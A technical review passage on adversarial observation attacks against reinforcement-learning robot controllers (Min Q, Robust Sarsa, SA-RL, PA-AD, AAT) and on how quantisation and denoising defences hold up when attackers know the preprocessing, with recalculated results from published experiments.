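Even the corrected gradient can point away from the nearest edge, and it tends to when the policy is good. Suppose the best action in each state is $3s$, so the network has learned the best action for every bin value. At 0.28 the best action is 0.84, and the rounded policy's 0.6 is already too low. The critic $-(a-0.84)^2$ has a positive slope at 0.6, so the attacker lowers the reading to try to reduce the action further. The search ends at 0.23, in the same cell, so the action stays at 0.6. Raising the reading past 0.30 would have changed the action to 1.2 and reduced $Q$ from −0.058 to −0.130.

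The reverse happens at a reading of 0.12, where the action of 0.6 is too high. The attacker therefore raises the reading, although the nearer edge is below it at 0.10. In both cases rounding has already moved the action in a harmful direction, and extending that error means moving the reading towards the middle of the cell. With one reading and bins twice as wide as the budget, this search would never leave its cell.

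In more dimensions the effect is weaker. Let the best action be $As$ for some matrix $A$, let the critic be $-\tfrac12(a-As)^\top H(a-As)$ with $H$ positive definite, and let $c$ be the bin value or codebook entry that the network receives. The direction in which $Q$ falls fastest is then

$$-A^\top H A\,(s-c),$$

which never points away from $c$. But each component depends on the rounding errors of all the readings, so some readings will still move towards their nearest edge, and taking signs disturbs the direction further. How often this weakens Min Q on a walking robot would have to be measured.

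An attacker can avoid the problem by evaluating the objective at several observations, for example by random sampling, as Pattanaik and colleagues do. This works because the forward pass is exact even where the gradient isn't. From a true reading of 0.28, a uniform draw from the whole box has a 30 per cent chance of passing 0.30, so ten draws all miss only about 3 per cent of the time. The attacker can then take gradient steps from the best draw. On Hopper, the full search over at most 2,048 rounded inputs would find the lowest $Q$ exactly.

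### When the victim's critic is a poor guide

SAC and DDPG train the policy to choose actions that its critic rates highly. The better they succeed, the closer the clean action is to a maximum of the critic, where the slope is zero. Sign steps turn even a tiny slope into a full-sized step, but the direction of that step may depend mostly on errors left over from training. If the slope were exactly zero, Min Q would need a random start, as Action Diff does.

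Near such a maximum, the two attacks also have similar objectives. Without a quantiser, changing the action by $\Delta a$ lowers $Q$ by about $\tfrac12\,\Delta a^\top H\,\Delta a$, where $H$ is now the critic's curvature in the action. Action Diff maximises the same expression with the inverse variance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ in place of $H$. SAC relates the two matrices because its bonus for randomness, weighted by $\alpha$, favours a distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. If $Q$ is quadratic in the action and $H$ is diagonal, this distribution is a Gaussian with $\Sigma^{-1} = H/\alpha$, so the two attacks rank all perturbations identically.

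Real SAC policies meet these conditions only roughly, and tanh complicates them further. Still, the connection may help explain why the attacks did nearly equal damage to Luu and colleagues' undefended Hopper policies, whose returns were 1,570 under Action Diff and 1,557 under Min Q.

The critic is also unreliable on actions that are rare in its training data. That data comes from actions the policy tried, while an attacker wants actions the policy would normally avoid. Even small errors can mislead the attacker. Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(100a)$ to the example critic changes its values by at most 0.01, but the ripple's slope varies between −1 and 1. This overwhelms the true slope of −0.2 near an action of 0.6, so the attacker follows the ripple. Zhang and colleagues warn that the attack fails when the critic is poorly learned, reacts sharply to small changes or gives useless gradients.

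Min Q needs a critic that takes an action as input, but PPO and TRPO learn only a value function $V(s)$. Zhang and colleagues tried attacking PPO policies by minimising $V(\tilde s)$ instead. This finds an observation of a bad state, but the action that suits that state may do no harm in the true state. Luu and colleagues report no Min Q result for PA-ATLA, a rival defence based on adversarial training, because it has no Q network.

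### How Robust Sarsa trains its own critic

Zhang and colleagues designed Robust Sarsa so that the attack's strength wouldn't depend on the critic left over from training. The attacker instead fits a new critic to the victim's behaviour. Sarsa is an older method for estimating action values, named after the five items it records at each step: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attacker repeats the following cycle.

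1. Run the victim with its policy fixed and record a batch of transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i, a'_i)$.
2. Compute the temporal-difference error for each transition. This is the gap between the critic's estimate for $(s_i,a_i)$ and the reward $r_i$ plus the discounted estimate for $(s'_i,a'_i)$.
3. Bound how much the critic's output could change if the action $a_i$ moved anywhere within a small box around it.
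4. Adjust the critic to reduce both the errors and the possible changes.

The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q_\theta(s'_i,a'_i)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first sum fits the critic to the rewards the victim collected. The second penalises sharp changes in value under small changes in action, such as the ripple above, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker can't compute the maximum exactly, so it uses convex relaxation, which gives a guaranteed upper bound on a network's output over a box of inputs.

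The radius of the box $B(a_i)$ starts at zero and grows during training. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, where actions lie between 0 and 1, it grows to 0.05. Starting with a wide box would probably make the critic nearly flat before it had learned anything about the rewards.

Once the critic is trained, the attack proceeds like Min Q, with $Q_\theta$ in place of the victim's critic, so it also works on PPO policies. The victim wasn't trained to maximise $Q_\theta$, so it hasn't adapted to that critic's errors. The slope may still be small if the victim's actions are close to the best available, since any accurate critic would also rate them near its maximum.

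The penalty makes the critic flatter as well as smoother. This has little effect on an attacker who uses sign steps, which ignore the gradient's magnitude, but a very large $\lambda$ would erase real differences in value between actions along with the false ones. Zhang and colleagues try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the critic whose attack gives the victim the lowest return.

Robust Sarsa doesn't solve the problem of rarely seen actions. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so if the attacker records it without adding noise, the data contain no outcomes for other actions in that state. The critic's gradient with respect to the action then depends on how the network generalises between similar states. A SAC or PPO policy that samples its actions gives the attacker data on more actions, but only near those the policy is most likely to take.

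An input transformation $T$ can affect this attack both when the critic is trained and when the gradient is computed. If the attacker records the deployed robot, the rewards already reflect $T$, so the new critic estimates the return of the composed policy even if the attacker doesn't know about $T$. The attacker needs to know $T$ only later, to compute the gradient. Luu and colleagues don't specify whether $T$ was in place when they recorded episodes for their gray-box version.

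### The original comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on DDPG policies, which have their own critic, and also trained a new critic without the smoothness penalty. This separates the effect of replacing the critic from the effect of smoothing it. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for undefended policies, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Task | No attack | Victim's own critic | New critic, no penalty | Robust Sarsa |
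|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 187 | 700 | 336 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 2,504 | 1,362 | 606 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −24.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,301 | 951 | 959 |

Robust Sarsa did more damage than the victim's own critic on three of the five tasks and less on Ant and Reacher. The difference was largest on Inverted Pendulum, where the attack didn't lower the return in any episode with either of the other two critics. An evaluator who tried only those critics would have called the policy perfectly robust. With the penalty, the return fell by more than 90 per cent at the same budget. On Walker2d, the gain came entirely from replacing the critic, since the penalty made no difference. Returns varied widely between episodes on some tasks. On Walker2d, the standard deviation was about 1,000 for both new critics, which is as large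 as the averages.

PPO policies have no Q network, so the second column of the next table shows the results of minimising $V(\tilde s)$. Humanoid is a simulated human figure with 376 readings.

| Task | No attack | Minimising V | Action Diff | New critic, no penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 2,225 | 914 |
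| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 716 | 1,036 |

Minimising $V$ had almost no effect on Walker2d and left Humanoid with a slightly higher return than no attack. Robust Sarsa did far more damage on all three tasks. The penalty made the attack much stronger on Hopper and Walker2d but weakened it on Humanoid.

The comparison somewhat favours the penalised critic. The attacker chose $\lambda$ by looking at the attacked returns, so Robust Sarsa had several attempts at each victim, whereas a critic without the penalty has no $\lambda$ to tune. The paper also gives two budgets for Hopper with PPO, 0.075 in the main results and 0.05 in the test of the penalty, although the Robust Sarsa returns are identical. If the critic without the penalty had the smaller budget, part of the gap between 2,757 and 779 comes from the difference in budget.

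Earlier results don't support the fixed order of strength that Luu and colleagues give their attacks, from weakest to strongest: random noise, Action Diff, Min Q, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD. On the DDPG policy for Ant, Action Diff reduced the return to 180, the attack using the victim's own critic to 187 and Robust Sarsa to 336. Zhang and colleagues also attacked policies they had trained to keep their actions steady under perturbation. On one of these, for Walker2d, the attack using the victim's own critic reduced the return to 1,210 and Robust Sarsa only to 2,224. An evaluator who has both critics should run both attacks and report the lower return for each policy.

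Zhang and colleagues also combined Robust Sarsa with Action Diff by minimising

$$\omega\,Q_\theta\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)-(1-\omega)\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)\big)$$

for several weights $\omega$, usually close to 1 because the values of $Q$ are much larger than the divergence. On the undefended DDPG policies this gave the lowest return of any attack on Ant, Reacher and Walker2d. On Inverted Pendulum it had no effect, although Robust Sarsa alone brought the return down to 92. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives Robust Sarsa back, so a search that included that value should have done about as well.

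A white-box version of the combined attack could be useful against quantisers. While a reading stayed in its starting cell, the critic's term would supply a direction and the divergence would contribute nothing. Once the reading crossed an edge, the divergence would push the action further from its clean value. Luu and colleagues tested the two objectives only separately.

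## Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Min Q and Robust Sarsa choose each perturbation without accounting for later ones. An attack that plans ahead may do better by briefly leaving the victim unperturbed, as in the gridworld where the agent has to walk through one particular square to reach a trap. An attacker can learn such plans with the same reinforcement learning algorithms that trained the victim.

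### The victim as part of the environment

Suppose that the victim's policy $\pi$ and the transformation $T$ are fixed and depend only on the current observation. The attacker picks an observation $\tilde s$, the robot responds with an action, and the physics produces the next state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$\hat p(s'\,|\,s,\tilde s) = \sum_a \pi\big(a\,|\,T(\tilde s)\big)\,p(s'\,|\,s,a),$$

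which depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice. The attacker therefore faces the ordinary Markov decision process mentioned earlier, with $\tilde s$ as the action and the victim's negated reward. A large penalty for any observation outside the box enforces the budget.

If the victim has no memory, the attacker faces a Markov decision process. Under mild conditions, such a process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the strongest attacker needs no memory either. If the victim does have memory, the robot's current state may not be enough. For example, the denoiser DMBP reuses its earlier estimates, so an attacker who sees only the robot's current state lacks some of the information that determines the victim's next action.

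*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses another gridworld to show that such an attack doesn't depend on flaws in a neural network. The agent stores its policy in a table and has solved the task exactly. It earns +1 at the target, where the game ends, and −1 whenever it enters a trap. An adversary that can shift the observed position by one cell makes the agent enter traps repeatedly, so its undiscounted reward falls without limit. A policy with memory, designed against that adversary, earned close to the full reward, though a new adversary trained against this second policy might still have found a weakness.

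### Learning the perturbations

SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' attack based on this idea, trains a neural network $\nu_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ to produce the perturbations. It repeats the following cycle.

1. The adversary reads the true state $s$ and draws a perturbation $\Delta$ from its output distribution.
2. The attack clips $s+\Delta$ to the box, which gives $\tilde s$.
3. The victim acts on $\tilde s$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$.
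4. The adversary records $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts $\phi$ to make the more damaging perturbations more likely.

Because the adversary records $\Delta$ from before the clipping, the clipping becomes part of its environment and replaces the penalty.

The attack never needs the victim's gradient. An episode's probability, given its starting state, is a product over time steps:

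$$\prod_t \nu_\phi(\Delta_t\,|\,s_t)\;\pi\big(a_t\,|\,T(\tilde s_t)\big)\;p(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t).$$

Only the first factor depends on $\phi$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes everything else. The gradient of the adversary's expected return $J$ is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\phi \log \nu_\phi(\Delta_t\,|\,s_t)\Big],$$

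where $G_t$ is the total reward the adversary collects from step $t$ onwards. The attacker differentiates its own network and nothing else. The victim, $T$ and the physics all influence $G_t$, but the attacker only has to observe the result. PPO uses a refined version of this estimate with the same property.

A learned adversary can get past a quantiser by sampling its perturbations. The earlier policy rounds its reading to the nearest multiple of 0.2, so with a true reading of 0.28 and a budget of 0.05, the adversary can cross the cell edge at 0.30. Suppose that crossing the edge reduces the victim's reward by one, and that the adversary draws $\Delta$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02. About 16 per cent of the draws cross the edge if the mean is 0, and about 31 per cent do if it is 0.01. The expected damage rises smoothly with the mean even though $T$ is flat on both sides of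 the edge, so PPO learns to push the reading up, whereas Min Q could fail at this reading.

The adversary's noise, like Action Diff's random start, must be large enough to cross a cell edge occasionally, and vector quantisation again makes this harder. If none of the adversary's trials leaves a cell, its reward doesn't depend on its output, so it can't learn.

Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO policies on four tasks and compared SA-RL with five other attacks. SA-RL produced the lowest return on every task. On Hopper, it reduced the return from 3,167 to 636, compared with 794 for Robust Sarsa. The difference was larger on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Robust Sarsa nearly stopped these robots, with returns of 268 and 489, while SA-RL made them run backwards, with returns of −872 and −660.

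### PA-AD's director and actor

For Ant, SA-RL's adversary outputs 111 numbers at every step, one for each reading, although the robot has only eight motors. Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) to search the smaller action space. Showing the victim $\tilde s$ in state $s$ is equivalent to replacing its action distribution $\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)$ with $\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)$, so the attacker can learn which actions do the most harm and use an ordinary gradient search to choose the readings.

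PA-AD has two parts. The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the actor is an optimisation routine that requires no training. For continuous actions, each time step runs as follows.

1. The director reads the true state $s$ and names a target action $\hat a$.
2. The actor searches the box for the observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target, by minimising $\|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|$.
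3. The victim acts on $\tilde s$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$.
4. The director records $(s,\hat a,-r,s')$ and later updates its network from these records.

If the victim is deterministic and the actor searches perfectly, this division does not reduce the maximum damage the attacker can do. The director can select any action that some allowed observation would produce, and the actor will find such an observation.

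The paper's formal proofs cover finite sets of actions. When the victim chooses among them at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. The attacker loses nothing by going to the limit, because when the probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the victim's value either never rises or never falls, so one end of the line is at least as damaging as any point between. This doesn't hold for torques, since a hard push on a joint may be less harmful than a moderate one, so in the continuous version the director picks a target action instead of a direction.

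Against a Gaussian policy like SAC's, the actor can aim the mean at the target. The director then has no control over the standard deviation, so the argument that holds for deterministic victims no longer applies. Sun and colleagues also describe a version that matches the whole distribution to a Gaussian around $\hat a$, but the attacker fixes that Gaussian's standard deviation in advance.

In the published implementation the actor takes a single gradient step of full size. Applied to the target-action objective, this gives

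$$\tilde s = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(J_\mu(s)^\top\big(\hat a-\mu(s)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the victim's mean action and $J_\mu$ its Jacobian. Every reading with a nonzero slope moves by the full $\varepsilon$, so the result is normally a corner of the box. If the network is roughly linear inside the box, these corners are the ones that move the action furthest in some direction. Hopper's box has 2,048 corners, but with three motors this formula can reach at most 112 of them. The director therefore has far fewer options to explore than an adversary that sets each reading separately.

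The drawback is that the actor can't make a small change. But the director learns from the victim's actual actions, so it can adapt to a crude actor. Sun and colleagues also note that PGD could replace the single step.

The paper leaves some doubt about which objective its actor used on the robots. It says that the victims were deterministic, and the target-action objective for such victims has no weighting parameter. Yet it reports tests on Ant and Walker2d in which it varies a weight $\lambda$ that belongs to a different objective, for victims that choose at random:

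$$\|\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\| + \lambda\,\cos\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)-\pi(\cdot\,|\,s),\,\hat a\big).$$

The results for $\lambda = 1$ equal the paper's main results on those two tasks. If this objective produced them, the actor needed a random start, because the gradient is undefined when $\tilde s = s$. The choice of $\lambda$ had little effect on the attack's strength, since Ant's return stayed between −2,239 and −2,597 for every $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5.

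### How the two learned attacks compare

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for undefended PPO policies.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Action Diff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

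PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three tasks and less on HalfCheetah. Its lead was largest on Ant, which has by far the most observation dimensions. The SA-RL results are the same as those in the 2021 paper, so Sun and colleagues probably reused them. If so, the two attacks may not have had equal amounts of training or tuning.

Both attacks also worked on policies trained to keep their actions steady under perturbation. On Ant, such a policy kept a return of 3,412 under Robust Sarsa and 2,511 under SA-RL, but PA-AD reduced it to −1,296. An evaluator who had only Robust Sarsa and SA-RL would have thought the policy fairly safe.

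The ranking of these attacks can reverse when a policy has trained against one of them. Sun and colleagues trained Hopper policies in alternation with PA-AD adversaries. The resulting policy's reward was 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, although they claim PA-AD is the strongest attack on robust models. PA-AD was still the stronger attack on the other three tasks. A defender who tests only with the attack used in training may therefore overestimate the policy's robustness.

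### Meeting the transformation without differentiating it

SA-RL accounts for $T$ whenever it trains against the deployed system. The attacker doesn't need to know $T$, or even that it exists, because $T$ affects the rewards and the robot's movements that the attacker learns from. PA-AD's director learns in the same way, but the actor searches with a gradient, so its result depends on whether that gradient includes $T$.

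The two-sensor denoiser described earlier replaces both readings with their average, and the network outputs $2x_1-x_2$. If a PA-AD attacker trains on the deployed system but takes the actor's gradient from the bare network, the actor raises one reading by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the other by $\varepsilon$, whatever target the director chooses. The average never changes, so more training won't help. An SA-RL attacker can discover by trial and error that raising both readings works, even without access to the network. PA-AD would also work if the actor's gradient included the denoiser's Jacobian.

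| Training set-up | Gradient of the victim | Where $T$ affects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL on the deployed system | none | rewards and next states |
| PA-AD on the deployed system, actor ignores $T$ | bare network | rewards and next states |
| PA-AD on the deployed system, actor includes $T$ | composed policy | rewards, next states and the search for each perturbation |
| PA-AD with $T$ removed | bare network | nowhere during training |

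Luu and colleagues used the last of these set-ups for their gray-box tests. Removing $T$ from a rounded or vector-quantised policy also changes how the robot behaves, because the network then acts on raw readings it wasn't trained on. So the adversary learns to disturb a robot that may move differently from the deployed one and visit different states.

For learned adversaries, gray-box access in this sense isn't halfway between black-box and white-box access. The gray-box attacker has the network's weights but trains against the wrong system, so a black-box attacker who runs SA-RL against the right system could well do more damage, even without the weights. Luu and colleagues didn't run SA-RL, so we can't tell from their experiment how often that happens.

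The black-box attacker still has to alter the readings during whole episodes, see the true state at every step, and observe the reward or work it out from the robot's movements. This takes more access than submitting single observations and reading off the actions. A copy of the robot's software running in a simulator would provide enough access, even if the attacker couldn't look inside the software.

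### What is unclear in the white-box version

Luu and colleagues describe PA-AD as a single network, trained with PPO, that reads $s$ and outputs $\tilde s$. This description fits SA-RL better than PA-AD. They say they follow the set-up of Sun and colleagues, but they mention neither a director nor an actor. They specify that the network ends in a tanh layer, which would suit either a target action or a perturbation scaled by $\varepsilon$.

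The only detail given for the white-box setting is that learned adversaries can use the complete policy, including its transformations, during training. If the adversary is a single network, it learns about the transformations $T$ only by interacting with the policy. The "white-box" adversary would then have no more information than a black-box attacker with access to the deployed system.

If the attack used a director and an actor, the actor needed some way to pass gradients through $T$. The paper gives the straight-through rule for vector quantisation but no rule for rounding. Using a derivative of zero for rounding would leave every observation unchanged, yet the rounded policies lost return under white-box PA-AD, so the code must have used some other gradient. It might have applied the straight-through estimator to rounding as well, or used the gradient of the network without $T$. These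 choices could produce attacks of different strength, which makes the PA-AD results harder to interpret than those of the three attacks whose objectives the paper states.

### Training time, tuning and missed optima

A gradient attack with a trained critic can start immediately, whereas a learned adversary must first train for millions of steps with the victim. Sun and colleagues trained adversaries for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 5 million on Ant. On Ant, a training run took 3.8 hours with PA-AD and 4.9 hours with SA-RL. Collecting the same 5 million steps on a physical robot that acts 20 times a second would take about 69 hours, excluding resets after falls.

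Finding a strong adversary usually takes more than one training run. The PA-AD returns in the table come from the strongest of 50 adversaries. If each was trained for as long as the run described above, the Ant result alone took 250 million steps and nearly 190 hours of computing. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result from several settings, and they used hundreds of adversaries to fully evaluate a policy.

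Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries on Walker2d with 216 combinations of learning rates and other PPO parameters to test how much the settings matter. Only one combination for SA-RL brought the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the undisturbed 4,472. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations brought the return below 2,000. An evaluator who tried ten of these combinations at random would miss SA-RL's single success 95 per cent of the time and all of PA-AD's successes about 11 per cent of the time.

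A poorly trained adversary makes a fragile victim look robust. In the Atari game Pong, Sun and colleagues attacked an agent that normally wins 21 to 0. An adversary trained with SA-RL reduced the agent's score from 21 to 20. One trained with PA-AD, using the same budget and number of training steps, reduced it to −21, the worst score possible. SA-RL probably learned so little because it has to choose a value for every pixel in this game.

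Neither attack is certain to find the worst case. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their trained adversary, because a neural network only approximates the solution to the underlying problem. Sun and colleagues also distinguish an optimal formulation from what training achieves in practice. The return under a learned adversary is an upper bound on the return under the best attack.

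### Using the history of the attack

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation from the current state alone. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) argues that this makes successive perturbations poorly coordinated. Its attack, AAT, uses a transformer, the type of sequence model behind large language models, to take past states, actions and perturbations into account. The attack works in four stages.

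1. The attacker collects episodes in which random or gradient-based perturbations disturb the victim.
2. Two value networks estimate each perturbation's advantage $A$, which measures how much it contributed to the attack compared with others in similar situations. The attack rescales this to $A/(1+\lambda|A|)$, which stays between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, so that a few extreme estimates can't dominate.
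3. The transformer learns to generate perturbations from the history and the rescaled advantage.
4. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

The value networks' estimates include later rewards, so the attack can target effects beyond the current step without further trial and error. Once trained, the attack needs only one forward pass per perturbation.

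The strongest attack on a fixed victim without memory depends only on the current state, so remembering past perturbations can't make it stronger. Remembering them may still make a good attack easier to learn from limited data. If the victim or a denoiser has memory, using the history could make stronger attacks possible.

He and colleagues report an improvement of about 3 per cent over earlier attacks trained on rewards. In the Atari game Breakout, AAT cut a PPO agent's score from 427 to 7, while the best competing attack cut it to 34. Against an agent trained with DQN, one competing attack was slightly stronger. They report that AAT outperformed every competing attack in white-box tests on continuous-control tasks. They limit the perturbation's overall length instead of limiting each reading separately, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table above.

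Their results for the older attacks are also a reason for caution. PA-AD left the DQN agent with a score of 46, while a simple one-step gradient attack left it with 34. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite order in the same game, with 44 for PA-AD and 86 for a one-step attack. The budgets and victims differ, but a learned attack that needs careful tuning can easily look weak when other researchers run it.

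He and colleagues tested AAT against three defences, none of which transforms the input. Extending the attack to a quantised policy would need some care. Its training loss is

$$\big(\pi(s+\delta)-a\big)^2+\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\delta$ is the generated perturbation and $a$ is the action that the attacker wants. If the attacker included a quantiser with its true derivative of zero, the first term would provide no gradient, and training would simply shrink the perturbation. The straight-through estimator would avoid this.

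Unlike SA-RL, which trains against the deployed system, AAT's black-box version trains on a substitute policy that the attacker builds, then transfers the perturbations to the real victim. A hidden transformation $T$ would affect its training only if the substitute had learned to imitate the victim with $T$ in place.

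## What one experiment found when attackers were shown the preprocessing

Luu and colleagues ran each attack twice against the same defended policies, once with the transformation $T$ hidden from the attacker and once with it disclosed. They released their paper as a preprint in August 2024. As of October 2026, it appears to have no journal version or independent replication, so the numbers below come from one group's code and one set of trained policies.

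### The set-up

Luu and colleagues trained SAC policies on the five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: 3 million time steps for Ant and Walker2d, 1 million for Hopper, and 200,000 for Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. They then tested each policy against random noise, Action Diff, Min Q, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD. Action Diff, Min Q and Robust Sarsa used ten steps of PGD, while PA-AD trained an adversary with PPO. Each reported return is an average over five runs of 50 episodes, with a standard deviation.

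The returns without an attack and under random noise are identical in the gray-box and white-box results, so both settings evidently used the same policies. Plain SAC has only one set of results because it has no transformation for an attacker to learn about.

A grid search over three to five candidates per task set the bin widths, the codebook sizes and the size of the denoisers' training perturbations. Each defence therefore had several chances to produce a good result, while plain SAC had one. The reported codebook for Walker2d has 100,000 entries, a size that isn't among the candidates listed for that task, so either the reported size or the list may contain a misprint.

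### How much protection is left

The paper reports that vector quantisation improves on plain SAC by 55 per cent when $T$ is hidden and by 50 per cent when the attacker knows it. For rounding, the gains are 31 and 20 per cent. Such figures come from averaging six returns on each task (unattacked, random noise and the four attacks), taking the percentage change from plain SAC, and averaging over the tasks. The paper describes the denoisers as ending up similar to plain SAC. The same calculation gives the autoencoder a gain of 24 per cent and the variational autoencoder 27 per cent when $T$ is hidden, and both gains fall to 5 per cent when the attacker knows $T$.

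Two of those six returns can't change when the attacker learns $T$, so the next table averages only the returns under the four attacks. It shows the gray-box return before the arrow and the white-box return after it.

| Task | Budget | Plain SAC | Rounding | Vector quantisation | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 81 | 998 → 859 | 4,579 → 4,409 | 1,668 → 466 | 1,842 → 526 |
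| Hopper | 0.075 | 1,313 | 2,100 → 2,014 | 2,966 → 2,664 | 1,661 → 1,328 | 1,663 → 1,463 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,215 | 5,976 → 4,916 | 5,292 → 5,237 | 4,195 → 3,987 | 4,125 → 3,923 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 413 | 785 → 594 | 763 → 696 | 695 → 339 | 641 → 212 |
| Reacher | 1.0 | −26.2 | −21.7 → −22.7 | −16.2 → −15.5 | −17.4 → −18.6 | −14.6 → −17.0 |
| Share of loss avoided | | | 45% → 29% | 63% → 58% | 32% → 11% | 32% → 9% |

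Percentage gains aren't useful here, because plain SAC averages only 81 on Ant and almost any defence looks enormous beside that. The last row instead gives the share of plain SAC's loss that each defence avoids, averaged over the tasks:

$$\frac{\text{defended return under attack} - \text{plain return under attack}}{\text{plain return without attack} - \text{plain return under attack}}.$$

On Walker2d, for example, plain SAC's return falls from 6,242 to 3,215 under attack, a loss of 3,027. The rounded policy avoids 91 per cent of that loss under the gray-box attack, with a return of 5,976, and 56 per cent under the white-box attack, with a return of 4,916.

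By this measure, vector quantisation keeps about nine-tenths of its protection when the attacker learns $T$, rounding keeps about two-thirds, and the denoisers keep a third or less. For the two quantisers, the paper's averages shrink in nearly the same proportions. The recalculation changes the ranking on Walker2d, where the paper's white-box average puts rounding slightly ahead only because the rounded policy scores 800 to 950 higher when there is no attack or the noise is random. Under the four white-box attacks, vector quantisation has the highest average on all five tasks.

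Each defence was tested on five tasks against four attacks, giving 20 comparisons. Letting the attacker know $T$ lowered the return in all 20 for the autoencoder, 18 for the variational autoencoder, 18 for rounding and 14 for vector quantisation. The earlier analysis of gradients would roughly predict this, because a denoiser's derivative is exact, while the identity is a reasonable substitute for rounding but a worse one for a codebook whose cells have neighbours in particular directions.

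### Denoisers that make the policy weaker

In Inverted Pendulum, a cart balances a pole, and the return is the number of time steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. With the variational autoencoder in front of it, the policy averaged 775 steps under gray-box Action Diff but only 245 under the white-box version. Plain SAC averaged 638, so adding the defence more than halved the return. The defence also lowered the return under Min Q (from 736 to 241) and PA-AD (from 188 to 121). It helped only under Robust Sarsa (from 89 to 240).

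A denoiser can make an attack stronger because nothing limits how far it moves the network's input. Without a denoiser, the attacker can change each input by at most 0.3, but an attacker who differentiates through one can look for small changes that it magnifies. Luu and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

The losses are also large on Ant. Under PA-AD, the autoencoder's return falls from 1,384 to −154 and the variational autoencoder's from 1,646 to −150, though plain SAC does even worse at −962. On Hopper, the autoencoder's white-box average is 1,328, nearly the same as plain SAC's 1,313.

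The denoisers can lower returns even without an attack. On Ant, either denoiser reduced the return from 6,859 to about 6,000, evidently because it distorted clean readings. On Hopper under random noise, the autoencoder policy had a return of 2,303, compared with 2,967 for plain SAC. The autoencoder had learned to undo Min Q perturbations, which differ from random errors.

The exception is Reacher, where both denoisers kept a clear advantage over plain SAC even though they were trained on perturbations only a quarter as large as those in the test. This may be because an autoencoder trained on real states tends to output something close to a real state, which could help when perturbations are large enough to produce readings that no working arm would give.

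### Rounding on Pendulum and Walker2d

With rounding on Inverted Pendulum, the choice of attack decides the verdict.

| | Action Diff | Min Q | Robust Sarsa | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 638 | 736 | 89 | 188 |
| Rounding, gray-box | 953 | 963 | 434 | 789 |
| Rounding, white-box | 934 | 946 | 272 | 223 |

Under white-box PA-AD, the rounded policy does little better than an undefended one. Rounding would appear to have nearly solved the task if it were tested only against white-box Action Diff and Min Q.

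The fall from 789 to 223 is odd, however, because the rounding is so fine. The bins are 0.05 wide, so if bins and budget are in the same units, rounding changes a reading by at most 0.025, while the attacker can change it by 0.3. A perturbation that large should survive rounding whether or not the attacker knows about it. One explanation is that the gray-box adversary trained with the rounding removed, and so learned to attack behaviour that the deployed policy doesn't show. Another is that the white-box adversary may have trained better by chance. The tuning experiments of Sun and colleagues showed that the return under a learned adversary depends heavily on how well its training went.

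The rounded policy's high returns under Action Diff and Min Q are hard to attribute to the rounding itself, because the policy learned from rounded readings in a separate training run and may have become less sensitive to errors than plain SAC.

Walker2d suits rounding better because the bins are twice as wide as the budget. With $T$ hidden, the four attacks reduced the rounded policy's return by only about 5 per cent from its unattacked value of 6,266. Every attack became stronger with access to $T$, and PA-AD improved the most, with the return under it falling from 5,968 to 4,019. Hopper has the same ratio of bin width to budget, but access to $T$ made little difference there.

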